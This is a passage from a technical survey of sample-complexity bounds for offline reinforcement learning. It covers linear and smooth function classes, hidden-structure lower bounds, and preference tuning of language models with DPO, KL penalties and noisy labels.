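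A perturbation can no longer change each reward separately. It has to change $\theta$ to $\theta+\delta$, which moves the reward of every pair by $\phi(z)^\top\delta$. Let $\Sigma=\sum_z\mu(z)\,\phi(z)\phi(z)^\top$ be the feature covariance of the data (without subtracting the mean), and let $\bar\phi=\sum_z d(z)\,\phi(z)$ be the average feature vector under the optimal policy's occupancy from $z_0$. With Gaussian reward noise and $n$ independent records,

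$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{n}{2\sigma_r^2}\,\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta,\qquad \text{change in the old policy's value at }z_0=\frac{\bar\phi^\top\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

We keep the KL budget of 1/4, so $\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta=\sigma_r^2/(2n)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\bar\phi$ and $\Sigma^{1/2}\delta$, shows that the best direction is $\delta\propto\Sigma^{-1}\bar\phi$ and gives

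$$(\text{separation})^2=\frac{1}{2n}\cdot\frac{\sigma_r^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\bar\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\phi.$$

Some individual rewards may fall under this perturbation, but the old policy's value at $z_0$ still rises, which is all that the proof needs.

The last factor replaces $1+\chi^2$. The two are equal if every pair has a feature of its own. Otherwise the new factor can be smaller but not larger, because it includes only the part of the density ratio $d/\mu$ that a linear function of the features can express.

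Suppose the only features are a constant and the dose $x$ of a drug. The factor is then $1+(\bar x-m)^2/v$, where $\bar x$ is the policy's average dose, and $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the recorded doses. If the recorded doses average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a policy that always gives 0.5 has a factor of 5. With 2,000 records, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\sigma_r=1$, the separation is 0.35, compared with 0.16 for a policy whose average dose matches the data. Without the linear model, the factor would be infinite, because a dose of exactly 0.5 has probability zero in continuous data. The model makes the problem learnable by assuming that the line continues from 0.3 to 0.5, but the data may contain little evidence for that.

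### Policy loss in linear models

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analysed a pessimistic algorithm for linear MDPs with $H$ steps. It works backwards from the last step. At each step it fits a regularised linear regression to the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and then subtracts a penalty of $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}$. The matrix $\Lambda_h$ is the identity plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the records for step $h$. If every pair has its own feature, the square root is $1/\sqrt{1+N}$ for a pair with $N$ records. With high probability,

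$$\text{policy loss}\ \le\ 2\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_z d^*_h(z)\,\big\lVert\Lambda_h^{-1/2}\phi(z)\big\rVert_2,$$

where $d^*_h(z)$ is how often the optimal policy visits pair $z$ at step $h$, and $\beta$ is of order $kH$, apart from a logarithm. The norm equals the square root in the penalty. The theorem needs no coverage assumption, since poor coverage simply makes the sum large.

This sum contains an average of norms, but the bound on values contains the norm of an average. Suppose a policy gives doses of 0.1 and 0.5 equally often. Its average dose is 0.3, as in the data, so the factor for estimating its value is 1, but its average norm is $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ times that of a policy that always gives 0.3. As in problems with few states, errors in different places can cancel in an estimated value, but policy losses can't.

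The matching lower bound of Jin and colleagues has the same structure as Yin and Wang's worst-case theorem. It uses a single decision and two instances that differ in which action is most likely to reach a lasting reward. If each candidate action has about $N$ records, a difference of order $1/\sqrt N$ in these chances can be undetectable from the data, so the loss is of order $H/\sqrt N$. The sum in the upper bound is of the same order, so the two bounds agree except for the factor $\beta$. With 10 features and 17 steps, $kH$ is 170, and a factor of 170 in the error corresponds to a factor of almost 29,000 in the amount of data.

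Part of that gap comes from using only two instances. Suppose a one-step problem has $k$ switches, the learner sets each to $+1$ or $-1$, and the features are the settings divided by $\sqrt k$. Each entry of $\theta$ is $+\delta$ or $-\delta$, and the settings in the data are random. With $\delta=\sqrt{k/n}$ and noise variance 1, even the best test gets each sign wrong 16% of the time. These errors give an expected loss of $0.32\,k/\sqrt n$, but $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$ for the best setting is only about $\sqrt{k/n}$. The loss is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt k$, which a comparison of two opposite settings would miss.

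*Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) proves a lower bound with this extra $\sqrt k$, first for two-player games and then for ordinary MDPs. The switches that produce this factor require $2^k$ actions. Better guarantees are possible when there are few actions. In that case, the algorithm in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) improves on the result of Jin and colleagues by a factor of order $k$.

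Even the amount of data needed to evaluate a fixed policy is not fully known. *High-probability sample complexities for policy evaluation with linear function approximation* (2023) gives a lower bound on the data needed to estimate the best linear coefficients. Temporal difference methods come within a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ of this bound, which is 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. The authors suspect that the gap comes mainly from the linear approximation itself, and they know of no method that closes it.

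### Smooth problems

A weaker assumption is that similar states and actions have similar consequences. Chen, Jiao and colleagues study problems where states have $d_x$ continuous dimensions and actions have $d_a$. They assume the probability densities of the reward and the next state have smoothness $\alpha$. Roughly, $\alpha=1$ means small changes in the inputs cause proportionally small changes in the densities, and $\alpha=2$ means the slopes also change gradually. They prove that $Q^*$ is then equally smooth.

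Their lower bound perturbs the density of the reward. The next state is uniformly distributed in every instance, whatever the state and action. The proof places $J$ small bumps on the state-action space, each of width about $h$ and height about $h^\alpha$, the greatest height that the smoothness assumption allows. There is room for about $h^{-(d_x+d_a)}$ of them. An instance is a pattern that says which bumps are present, and $f_v(x,a)$ is the sum of the bumps in pattern $v$. The reward density is tilted so that the mean reward changes by

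$$f_v(x,a)-\gamma b_v,$$

where $b_v$ is the average over next states of the highest bump value that an action can reach. The second term cancels the change in future value exactly, so $Q^*$ is a constant plus $f_v$.

The rest follows the earlier Fano proof about signs, with bumps in place of states. The KL divergence per record is of order $h^{2\alpha}$. The proof works as long as $n h^{2\alpha}$ is at most a small multiple of $J$, so $h$ can be of order $n^{-1/(d_x+d_a+2\alpha)}$. The root-mean-square error in $Q^*$ is then at least of order

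$$h^\alpha=n^{-\alpha/(d_x+d_a+2\alpha)}.$$

Ignoring constants, if $d_x=3$, $d_a=1$ and $\alpha=2$, a million records give about 1,000 bumps, each covering about 1,000 records. The bumps are about 0.03 high, which is also the standard error of the average of 1,000 rewards with standard deviation 1. Narrower bumps would be harder to detect, but they would also have to be lower.

Chen, Jiao and colleagues use diffusion models, generative models that turn random noise into realistic samples, to learn the reward and next-state distributions from two batches of data. Their method then generates rewards and next states, and uses a third batch to fit a neural network that satisfies the Bellman equation as closely as possible. Its error is of order $n^{-\alpha/(2d_x+d_a+2\alpha)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the total sample size across all batches. The extra $d_x$ arises because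 a transition density has three arguments (the state, the action and the next state), but $Q^*$ has only two.

| State dimensions | Action dimensions | Smoothness $\alpha$ | Data to halve the error, lower bound | Data to halve the error, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 times | 11 times |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 16 times | 45 times |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 times | 13 times |
| 11 | 0 | 2 | 181 times | 8,192 times |

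The last row has as many state dimensions as the sepsis experiment, with its nine separate dose combinations adding no dimension.

The paper also states the better rate, $n^{-\alpha/(d_x+d_a+2\alpha)}$, for its own method, but $n$ in that rate counts only the third batch. In the example with three state dimensions, a third batch of 10,000 records also requires about 316,000 records for learning the transitions, ignoring constants.

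The lower bound has the right exponent, at least when the data are spread evenly over states and actions. A Bellman update averages the next state's value over a density that varies smoothly with the state and action, so the updated function is smooth even if the original function was not. A learner can therefore regress the reward plus the estimated next value on the state and action, without estimating the transition density. The largest error of standard local regression is of order $n^{-\alpha/(d_x+d_a+2\alpha)}$, up to logarithmic factors. Repeating the regression with fresh data for a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$ multiplies this error by at most about $1/(1-\gamma)$. The difference between 16 and 45 therefore comes from estimating the transition density.

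The method's guarantee also relies on a demanding coverage condition. For the actions whose value is within $\delta$ of the best, the ratio of their frequency under a near-optimal policy to their frequency in the data must stay bounded as $\delta$ shrinks. This fails, for example, when the data are spread evenly over doses and the value falls off quadratically on either side of a single best dose. The doses with value within $\delta$ of the best then form an interval of width proportional to $\sqrt\delta$, so the ratio grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt\delta$.

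The lower bound doesn't capture errors that build up over time, because the next state never depends on the action. It therefore contains no power of the effective horizon. The bound also assumes uniform data. In a region where the data are ten times sparser, the same argument allows wider and higher bumps, and the error grows by a factor of $10^{\alpha/(d_x+d_a+2\alpha)}$. This factor is only 1.8 in the example, compared with 3.2 when states are unrelated, because the learner can use records from a wider neighbourhood.

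Knowing more about a problem can reduce its dimension. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (Lee, Cristello Sarteau and Kosorok, 2026) studies decisions that repeat in stages, such as morning, daytime and overnight care in type 1 diabetes. Fitting a separate Q-function for each stage makes the error rate depend on the hardest stage instead of the combined dimension. If the exponent above applied, halving the error for three stages with four dimensions each would take 16 times as much data when fitting them separately, and 256 times as much when fitting them as one twelve-dimensional problem.

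### A list of candidate functions

The most general approach gives the learner a set $\mathcal F$ of candidate Q-functions, such as all those a certain neural network can represent. The basic assumption, called realizability, is that $Q^*$ is in $\mathcal F$. If $\mathcal F$ has only a few members, a modest amount of data might seem enough to find the right one.

It is hard to check a candidate $f$ against the Bellman equation because each record contains only one random next state. The squared difference between the two sides of the equation therefore includes noise as well as error. The amount of noise depends on $f$, so the candidate with the smallest squared difference may not have the smallest error.

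Bellman completeness solves this problem. It requires the learner to have a set $\mathcal G$ containing the Bellman update of every $f$ in $\mathcal F$. The learner can then find the member of $\mathcal G$ that best predicts the right-hand side for $f$, and subtract its squared error to remove the noise. Unlike realizability, completeness can fail when functions are added to $\mathcal F$, because $\mathcal G$ must contain their updates too. The smoothness assumptions of Chen, Jiao and colleagues make every Bellman update smooth, which supplies a form of completeness, so avoiding completeness, as their paper presents its analysis as doing, is less of an advantage than it seems.

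Realizability alone may not be enough for accurate estimation, even with linear functions and no noise. Let state A give no reward and lead to state B, which returns to itself and pays an unknown reward $r$ between 0 and 1 at each step. There is one feature, equal to $\gamma$ in A and 1 in B. The values of A and B are $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$ and $r/(1-\gamma)$, so they are linear in the feature for every $r$. Suppose the data contain only A. The feature covariance is $\gamma^2$, or 0.81 for $\gamma=0.9$, which is close to the largest possible value of 1. But every record contains a reward of 0 and a move to B, which gives no information about $r$. The value of B could be anything from 0 to 10, so any estimate of it has an error of at least 5 for some $r$, however large the dataset is.

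This doesn't contradict the results for linear MDPs. There, the rewards themselves are linear in the features, so a reward of 0 in A would imply a reward of 0 in B. When only the values are linear, good coverage of the features can't replace coverage of the states. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves a general version with many features. Its hard instance also has only one action. The required sample size is at least exponential and potentially infinite, depending on how well the data cover the features.

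Collecting data in B would solve the two-state example. Zanette (2020) showed in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* that a better choice of data is not always enough. The learner gets the best data distribution that can be chosen in advance for the whole class of problems, and observes exact rewards and transitions. The informative rewards lie in a small cap of a high-dimensional sphere, and the number of points needed to search every possible cap grows exponentially with the dimension.

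Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) showed that a learner can still need a number of records that grows as a power of the number of states, even when the data cover the states and actions of every policy and the function class contains every policy's Q-function. Their construction hides which of many intermediate states belong to a special group, and a learner with too few records almost never sees the same intermediate state twice.

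### Four candidates are too many

Completeness would rule out several of these examples, but realizability, completeness and coverage of one optimal policy are still not enough together. Liu, Snyder and Wei proved this in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*. Their decision problem has three stages.

1. In the first state, the learner chooses between actions $u$ and $v$. One pays 1 with probability 1/2, and the other with probability $1/2+\Delta$. The better-paying action leads to a random state in a large group $W_B$, and the other to a random state in a group $W_A$ of the same size.
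2. Every state in the two groups has one action, which pays nothing. It leads from $W_A$ to a state $s_A$ and from $W_B$ to a state $s_B$.
3. In $s_B$, action $z$ pays 1 and is the best choice. In $s_A$, action $z$ pays 0. Of the other two actions there, $x$ and $y$, one pays 1 and the other pays −2.

The data contain $u$ and $v$ equally often, and only $z$ in the last stage. The optimal policy reaches $s_B$ and takes $z$, so the data cover it well, with $C^*$ at most 2. This policy earns $1.5+\Delta$ on average. A learner who ends up in $s_A$ can't tell $x$ from $y$, and can do no better than take $z$ and earn nothing there.

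The learner therefore needs to find out whether $u$ or $v$ leads to $W_B$, and the candidate functions don't help. A learner who knew whether $x$ or $y$ was good could also earn 1 from $s_A$, so $Q^*$ is exactly 1 in every state of both groups. There are only four candidates, because either $u$ or $v$ can be better in the first state and either $x$ or $y$ can be better in $s_A$. All four are consistent with Bellman completeness.

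The better action can be identified from the records in two ways. One is to compare the rewards in the first state, but detecting a difference of $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ records. The other is to find a state that appears in two kinds of record. If $u$ led to state $w$ in one record, and $w$ leads to $s_B$ in another, then $u$ is the right choice. Such matches are rare until the number of records is comparable to the square root of the number of states. With $n$ records per stage and $m$ states per group, the total variation distance is at most $6n^2/m+4\sqrt n\,\Delta$ if $m\ge4n^2$. For $n=1{,}000$, $m=60$ million and $\Delta=0.001$, the expected policy loss is at least 0.39, and the best possible value is 1.5.

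In the earlier bounds, a learner that failed to distinguish two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$ lost about $\Delta$ per decision. Here $u$ and $v$ differ by only $\Delta$ in $Q^*$, but the learner loses about 1 if it chooses the wrong one. This is because $Q^*$ gives the value of an action when all later actions are optimal, and this learner can't act optimally in $s_A$.

### Noise and hidden structure

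Setting $\Delta=0$ and making the first reward exactly 1/2 removes all the reward noise from this problem. Any perturbation to the reward of a pair in the data would then be noticed. The problem remains as hard as before, because the only thing to learn is which action leads to which group. The table shows the loss in this noiseless version, again with 60 million states in each group. A learner chooses correctly if it finds a match and otherwise has to guess. For comparison, the last column shows a worst-case loss due to reward noise, which falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

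| Records per stage | Chance of a match | Expected loss, hidden groups | Loss from reward noise, relative to 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 57% | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 20,000 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 30,000 | 99.9% | 0.0003 | 0.18 |

Averaging reduces noise a little with every record, but with hidden groups, the first thousand records provide almost no information, and then a single coincidence is enough to answer the question. A flat learning curve is therefore weak evidence that more data would not help.

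Complete trajectories would also solve the problem, since each would show whether $u$ led to $s_A$ or $s_B$. The lower bound therefore depends on the data being isolated transitions. Liu and colleagues restore it for trajectories by repeating the middle stage many times and adding a second action there. This action sends the process to a random state in either group. The recorded policy takes it half the time, so where a long trajectory ends almost never depends on its original group. The action carries a penalty of 2, so an optimal policy never uses it. The number of trajectories required is then at least of order $\min\{2^H,\sqrt S,1/\Delta^2\}$, ignoring powers of $H$.

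The construction would not work with a linear function class, because such a class has to contain the average of any two candidates. In $s_A$, the average of the candidate in which $x$ is good and the one in which $y$ is good gives both actions a value of −0.5, so $z$ has the highest value, 0. In $s_B$, $z$ is still worth 1. The Bellman update of this average is therefore 0 throughout $W_A$ and 1 throughout $W_B$. Completeness would require the class to contain that update, which would reveal the hidden groups.

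Liu and colleagues summarise which combinations of assumptions are enough to keep the number of records needed for learning from growing with the number of states. The table gives the main cases.

| Functions in the class | Policies that the data cover | Further assumption | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-functions of all policies | All | None | No |
| $Q^*$ | All | Completeness | Yes |
| Q-functions of all policies | One good policy | Completeness | Yes |
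| $Q^*$ | One good policy | Completeness, linear class | Yes |
| $Q^*$ | One good policy | Completeness, general class | No |
| $Q^*$ | One good policy | Completeness, large action gaps | Yes |

The last row is one of their own positive results. If every candidate function has a best action in each state that beats the others by at least $\Delta$, they bound the loss by a quantity of order $1/(\Delta\sqrt n)$, ignoring the horizon, the coverage and the size of the classes. The data requirement grows as $1/\Delta^2$, as it does in the lower bound until the $\sqrt S$ term determines that bound instead.

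The algorithm behind this result separates estimating the values from deciding what to do. Suppose the data leave two candidate value functions for a single decision. Action $x$ has reward 1 and $y$ has reward 0 under one candidate, these rewards are swapped under the other, and $z$ has reward 0.99 under both. Choosing the best action for one candidate loses 1 if the other is correct, while choosing $z$ loses only 0.01 in either case. The usual pessimistic method for $Q^*$ picks the candidate with the lowest optimal value and then takes that candidate's best action, so it never chooses $z$. The new algorithm chooses $z$ because it compares policies across all the remaining candidates.

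## Do the bounds apply to language models tuned on fixed preference data?

Tuning a language model on a fixed set of human preferences is an offline problem with too many states and actions to enumerate. The state is a prompt $x$, and the action is a whole response $a$. The model answers once, so there is only one step, and $Q^*(x,a)$ is the mean reward $r(x,a)$ of the response. Each record in the data contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the one that an annotator preferred, but no rewards.

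Most of the theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the label depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$\Pr(a_1\text{ preferred to }a_2\mid x)=s\big(r(x,a_1)-r(x,a_2)\big),\qquad s(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Two equally good responses each win half the time. A response with a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time.

### The two-point calculation with comparisons

Suppose the reward difference between two responses is $u$ in one instance and $u+D$ in the other. If $D$ is small, one label adds about $p(1-p)D^2/2$ to the KL divergence, where $p=s(u)$. For an even comparison, $p(1-p)$ is 1/4 and the label adds about $D^2/8$. No comparison can add more, so a lower bound can always use this value. A noisy reward with standard deviation 1 gave $D^2/2$, four times as much. A lopsided comparison adds much less information. If one response's reward is higher by 5, that response wins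 99.3% of the time, and the label carries about 1/38 as much information as one from an even comparison.

With 1,000 comparisons of the same two responses and the usual KL budget of 1/4, $D$ can be 0.045. That raises the expected number of wins from 500 to 511, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 16.

Now let the alternative instance change every reward by $\delta(x,a)$, and suppose that both responses in a record come independently from the data distribution $\mu(a\mid x)$. The average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, so for $n$ comparisons

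$$\mathrm{KL}\ \le\ \frac n4\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\,\delta(x,a)\big].$$

With preference data, the budget limits only the variance of $\delta$, rather than its average square as with recorded rewards. Raising the rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same amount therefore uses none of the budget. For example, rewards of 0.2 and 0.5 produce the same comparisons as 0.7 and 1.0, so any estimate of $Q^*$ is off by at least 0.25 in one of these cases, however many comparisons there are. This error is harmless because both cases give the responses the same ranking.

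What matters is how much a policy $d(a\mid x)$ improves on the policy that produced the data. The perturbation changes this improvement by $\mathbb E_x\big[\sum_a(d-\mu)\,\delta\big]$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest change within the budget is

$$\text{separation}=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}},$$

where $\chi^2$ is the density-ratio variance, averaged over prompts. If a policy always gives a response that makes up 1% of the data, $\chi^2$ is 99, and 10,000 comparisons leave a separation of 0.1. The earlier formula had $1+\chi^2$. The 1 disappears because a policy that matches the data has an improvement of exactly zero, which needs no estimating.

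### A lower bound for offline preference learning

Developers usually don't want the model to move too far from where it started. They add a penalty for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi[r(x,a)]-\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

The best policy for this objective is $\pi^*(a\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,a)}$. Common settings of $1/\eta$ are between 0.01 and 0.1, so $\eta$ is between 10 and 100.

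Direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves this formula for the reward, which equals $\frac1\eta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ up to a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the policy so that the rewards the policy implies make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. The two-point method applies to DPO as it does to any other algorithm.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for all such methods. Its hard instances have one prompt and $d$ possible responses. The target policy is nearly uniform in every instance, but the reference model gives one response almost always and each of the others with probability about $1/C$. $C$ is the paper's coverage measure, a worst-case ratio of feature variances. It is about $e^R$ if the target's log-odds are within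 a total distance $R$ of the reference model's.

Only about $2n/C$ of the comparisons include any particular rare response, so the error in its log-odds is of order $\sqrt{C/n}$. Adding up the errors over all the responses gives the theorem:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_a\lvert\hat\theta(a)-\theta(a)\rvert\Big]\ \gtrsim\ d\sqrt{\frac Cn},\qquad \mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\hat\pi)\big]\ \gtrsim\ \min\Big\{\frac Cn,\ \frac1{d^2}\Big\},$$

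where $\theta$ contains the target's log-odds.

The KL bound depends on the number of responses through $C$. With 100 responses and $C=10{,}000$, the target gives each rare response 1% of the time and the reference model gives it 0.01% of the time, so the density ratio is 100. In terms of that ratio, the bound is $d\times\text{ratio}/n$. If $R$ instead limits the root of the summed squares, the bound no longer depends on the dimension. The worst reference model then makes a single response extremely rare, and only that response's log-odds are hard to learn.

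The bound also leaves out $\eta$. Log-odds change by $\eta$ times the change in reward, so by the calculation above the KL error should be of order $\eta^2C/n$ once $n$ is large. With $\eta=10$, that is 100 times the printed bound.

### Sampling fresh responses

The same paper analyses an on-policy version of DPO. In each round, the model generates new responses, an annotator compares them, and the model trains on the new batch. Good responses that were rare at first become common, so later batches are more informative.

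To reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in the log-odds, offline learning needs at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. If $\eta$ is about $R$, the on-policy method needs at most the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, ignoring constants, further logarithms and the dimension. For $C=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these formulas give a million comparisons for offline learning and 45,000 for the on-policy method. Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation, but that is true only of the factor that multiplies $C$, and the on-policy bound still has a term in $1/\varepsilon^2$. The on-policy guarantee also has very large constants. For ten responses, the required batch size is about 2.8 million times $C$, before logarithms, so the theorem is a better guide to scaling than to the saving to expect.

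Kim and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with labels from a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another model judges the answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 32.0% to 41.3% with three passes over fixed data, or to 45.4% with three rounds of fresh responses. In a smaller summarisation experiment, offline DPO stopped improving after the first pass, while the on-policy version kept improving. That on-policy model also trained on five times as many labelled comparisons, so its advantage may be due to fresh data, more data or both.

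### Why the penalty makes the loss quadratic

For the penalised objective, policy loss has a simple exact form. Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and averaging over the learned policy gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi,\pi^*)\big].$$

If the learner uses estimated rewards with small errors $e(x,a)$ in the formula for $\pi^*$, this is approximately

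$$\frac\eta2\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi^*}\,e(x,a)\big].$$

The loss is quadratic because the penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with the rewards. A small move away from the maximum of a smooth objective lowers the objective only in proportion to the square of the move's size. Without the penalty, a tiny error in the rewards can switch the choice from one response to another.

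Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, $\eta$ is 10 and the true reward difference is 0.1. The best policy gives the better response 73% of the time. Estimating the difference as 0.15 raises this to 82%, for a loss of 0.0021. An estimate of 0.125 halves the error and reduces the loss to 0.0006, just over a quarter as much. Squared reward errors shrink as $1/n$, so the loss does too, and the data needed for a loss of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

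Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, proved that no algorithm can do much better. Their instances have $S$ prompts with two responses each. The reference model gives one response with probability $1/C$, and that response has a reward advantage of about $\ln(C-1)/\eta$, just enough to offset its rarity. The best policy therefore gives both responses about equally often, which makes it sensitive to small changes in reward. The rare response's reward is then raised or lowered by $\delta$, separately for each prompt. For a prompt where two instances differ, the losses of any policy add up to at least

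$$\frac2\eta\,\ln\cosh\!\Big(\frac{\eta\delta}2\Big).$$

This is about $\eta\delta^2/4$ if $\eta\delta$ is small and close to $\delta$ if it is large, so one formula covers both the quadratic and the ordinary case. Setting $\delta=\sqrt{SC/n}$ keeps the signs hidden, and Assouad's method gives a loss of at least order

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\eta SC}n,\ \sqrt{\frac{SC}n}\Big\}.$$

Zhao and colleagues prove this for noisy reward scores and then adapt it to comparisons. The printed constant for comparisons is $e^{-36}/32$, or about $10^{-17}$. Using the $D^2/8$ rule, the KL divergence between datasets is at most 1 instead of 36, which raises the constants to about 0.01 for the first term and 0.03 for the second. (The printed theorem also has $C^2$ in place of $C$ in one of its terms, but the proof supports only $C$. This makes no difference for small $\varepsilon$.)

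The bound grows when there are more than two responses. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds for noisy scores that match up to logarithmic factors, with $SAC$ in place of $SC$ for $A$ responses. The factor $A$ appears because the penalty makes the best policy spread over all equally good responses. If the reference model is uniform and a third of the responses are good, $C$ is only about 3 when $\eta$ is large. But each response has only $n/A$ records, so a reward difference of order $\sqrt{A/n}$ is too small to detect. Instances with a single best response don't show this extra factor of $A$, because $C$ itself then grows with $A$.

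The table shows the data that these bounds require, as a multiple of $SAC$ and without constants or logarithms.

| Target loss | $\eta=10$ | $\eta=100$ | $\eta=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The faster rate begins only when the loss falls below $1/\eta$. It also applies to an easier target, which is to match the best penalised policy. If the reference model gives the highest-reward response with probability $1/C$, that policy can fall short of the highest reward by as much as $\ln(C)/\eta$. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$ requires $\eta=\ln(C)/\varepsilon$, and the data requirement $\eta SAC/\varepsilon$ then grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ again, apart from the logarithm. The penalty therefore doesn't avoid the earlier lower bounds on reward.

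Replacing the KL penalty with the chi-square divergence can remove the dependence on coverage. Zhao and colleagues then need data of order $\eta/\varepsilon$ times the logarithm of the size of the reward class, whatever the value of $C$. The chi-square penalty rises so steeply for responses that are rare under the reference model that the best policy hardly uses them.

### Noisy labels

Annotators make mistakes, and some datasets contain deliberate errors to protect privacy. If each label is correct with probability $q$, an even comparison carries $(2q-1)^2$ times as much information as it would if labels were always correct. So 10,000 such comparisons carry as much information as 6,400 correctly labeled ones if 10% of labels are flipped, and as much as 2,500 if 25% are flipped.

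Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, proved upper and lower bounds that include this reduction in sample size. When privacy is strong, both bounds depend on privacy in the same way. They also tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 38,821 comparisons whose labels were flipped at random with probability 47.5%, 38% or 12%, leaving the equivalent of about 97, 2,300 or 22,500 clean comparisons. The win rates were 53.0%, 55.4% and 60.7% respectively, compared with 53.8% before preference tuning. DPO with clean labels reached 70.4%, though part of its advantage may come from the different training method.

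### Several steps, and one label for the whole trajectory

A conversation or a task with tools involves a series of decisions. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, showed that Q-learning can keep the $1/\varepsilon$ rate over $H$ steps. Their algorithm replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with the soft maximum

$$V(s)=\frac1\eta\,\ln\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,a)}.$$

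Without pessimism, the data requirement contains the factor $e^{\eta H(H+1)}$, which is about $10^{48}$ for $\eta=1$ and $H=10$. Pessimism reduces it to order $\eta H^7SAC/\varepsilon$.

The rewards in their model are noiseless, but a random move to a good or bad state can simulate a noisy reward. The one-step lower bound therefore also applies to processes with at least two steps, so the factor $\eta SAC/\varepsilon$ is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. There is no evidence that the factor $H^7$ is also unavoidable.

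Their algorithm also receives a reward after every step, whereas human feedback often covers only the finished result. Ren and Xie (2026) studied feedback on whole trajectories, without a KL penalty, in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They proved that with one score per trajectory, the best achievable policy loss from $n$ trajectories is of order $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$, ignoring logarithms. This is $H$ times the loss with a reward at every step, so reaching the same loss takes $H^2$ times as many trajectories, or 289 times as many for 17 steps.

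A short calculation shows where the extra factor comes from. Suppose the score is either 0 or $H$, with a mean equal to the total reward. Changing the reward of one step by $\delta$ changes the probability of a score of $H$ by $\delta/H$, so a change of order $H/\sqrt n$ can be too small to detect from the data. A learner who can't tell which action is better at each of $H$ steps then loses reward of order $H\times H/\sqrt n$. If the score were instead the sum of $H$ independent noisy rewards, it would be less noisy, and the same calculation would give a loss of order $H^{1.5}/\sqrt n$.

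Ren and Xie obtain the same dependence on $H$, $C$ and $n$ from comparisons of whole trajectories, apart from a constant that depends on the preference model. That constant can be large because the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by as much as $H$, and a Bradley–Terry comparison gives about 5,500 times less information when the difference is 10 than when it is zero.

Some tasks, such as mathematical proofs, succeed only if every step is right. Suppose each of the $H$ steps has two possible actions and the recorded choices are random. A success then appears only once in $2^H$ trajectories, or about once in a million for 20 steps, even though the data cover every individual action well ($C=2$). Ren and Xie prove that any offline learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories for such objectives.

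### Where the assumptions fit badly

The Bradley–Terry model gives every response a single reward, which implies a consistent ranking, but real preferences can be circular. If 60% of annotators prefer the first of three responses to the second, 60% prefer the second to the third, and 60% prefer the third to the first, no set of rewards fits their preferences. Kim and colleagues note that AI annotators may not fit the model either, and that a tuned model ends up with the preferences of the people or AI systems that supplied the labels. More data then reduces the random error in the estimated reward, but the estimate still approaches the wrong reward.

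The theorems also usually assume that the responses came from the reference model. With a penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, this assumption guarantees that $C$ is at most $e^\eta$, although this limit is already about 22,000 for $\eta=10$. But developers can also use responses that other models wrote. Coverage then depends on those models, and some of the responses needed for tuning may be missing.

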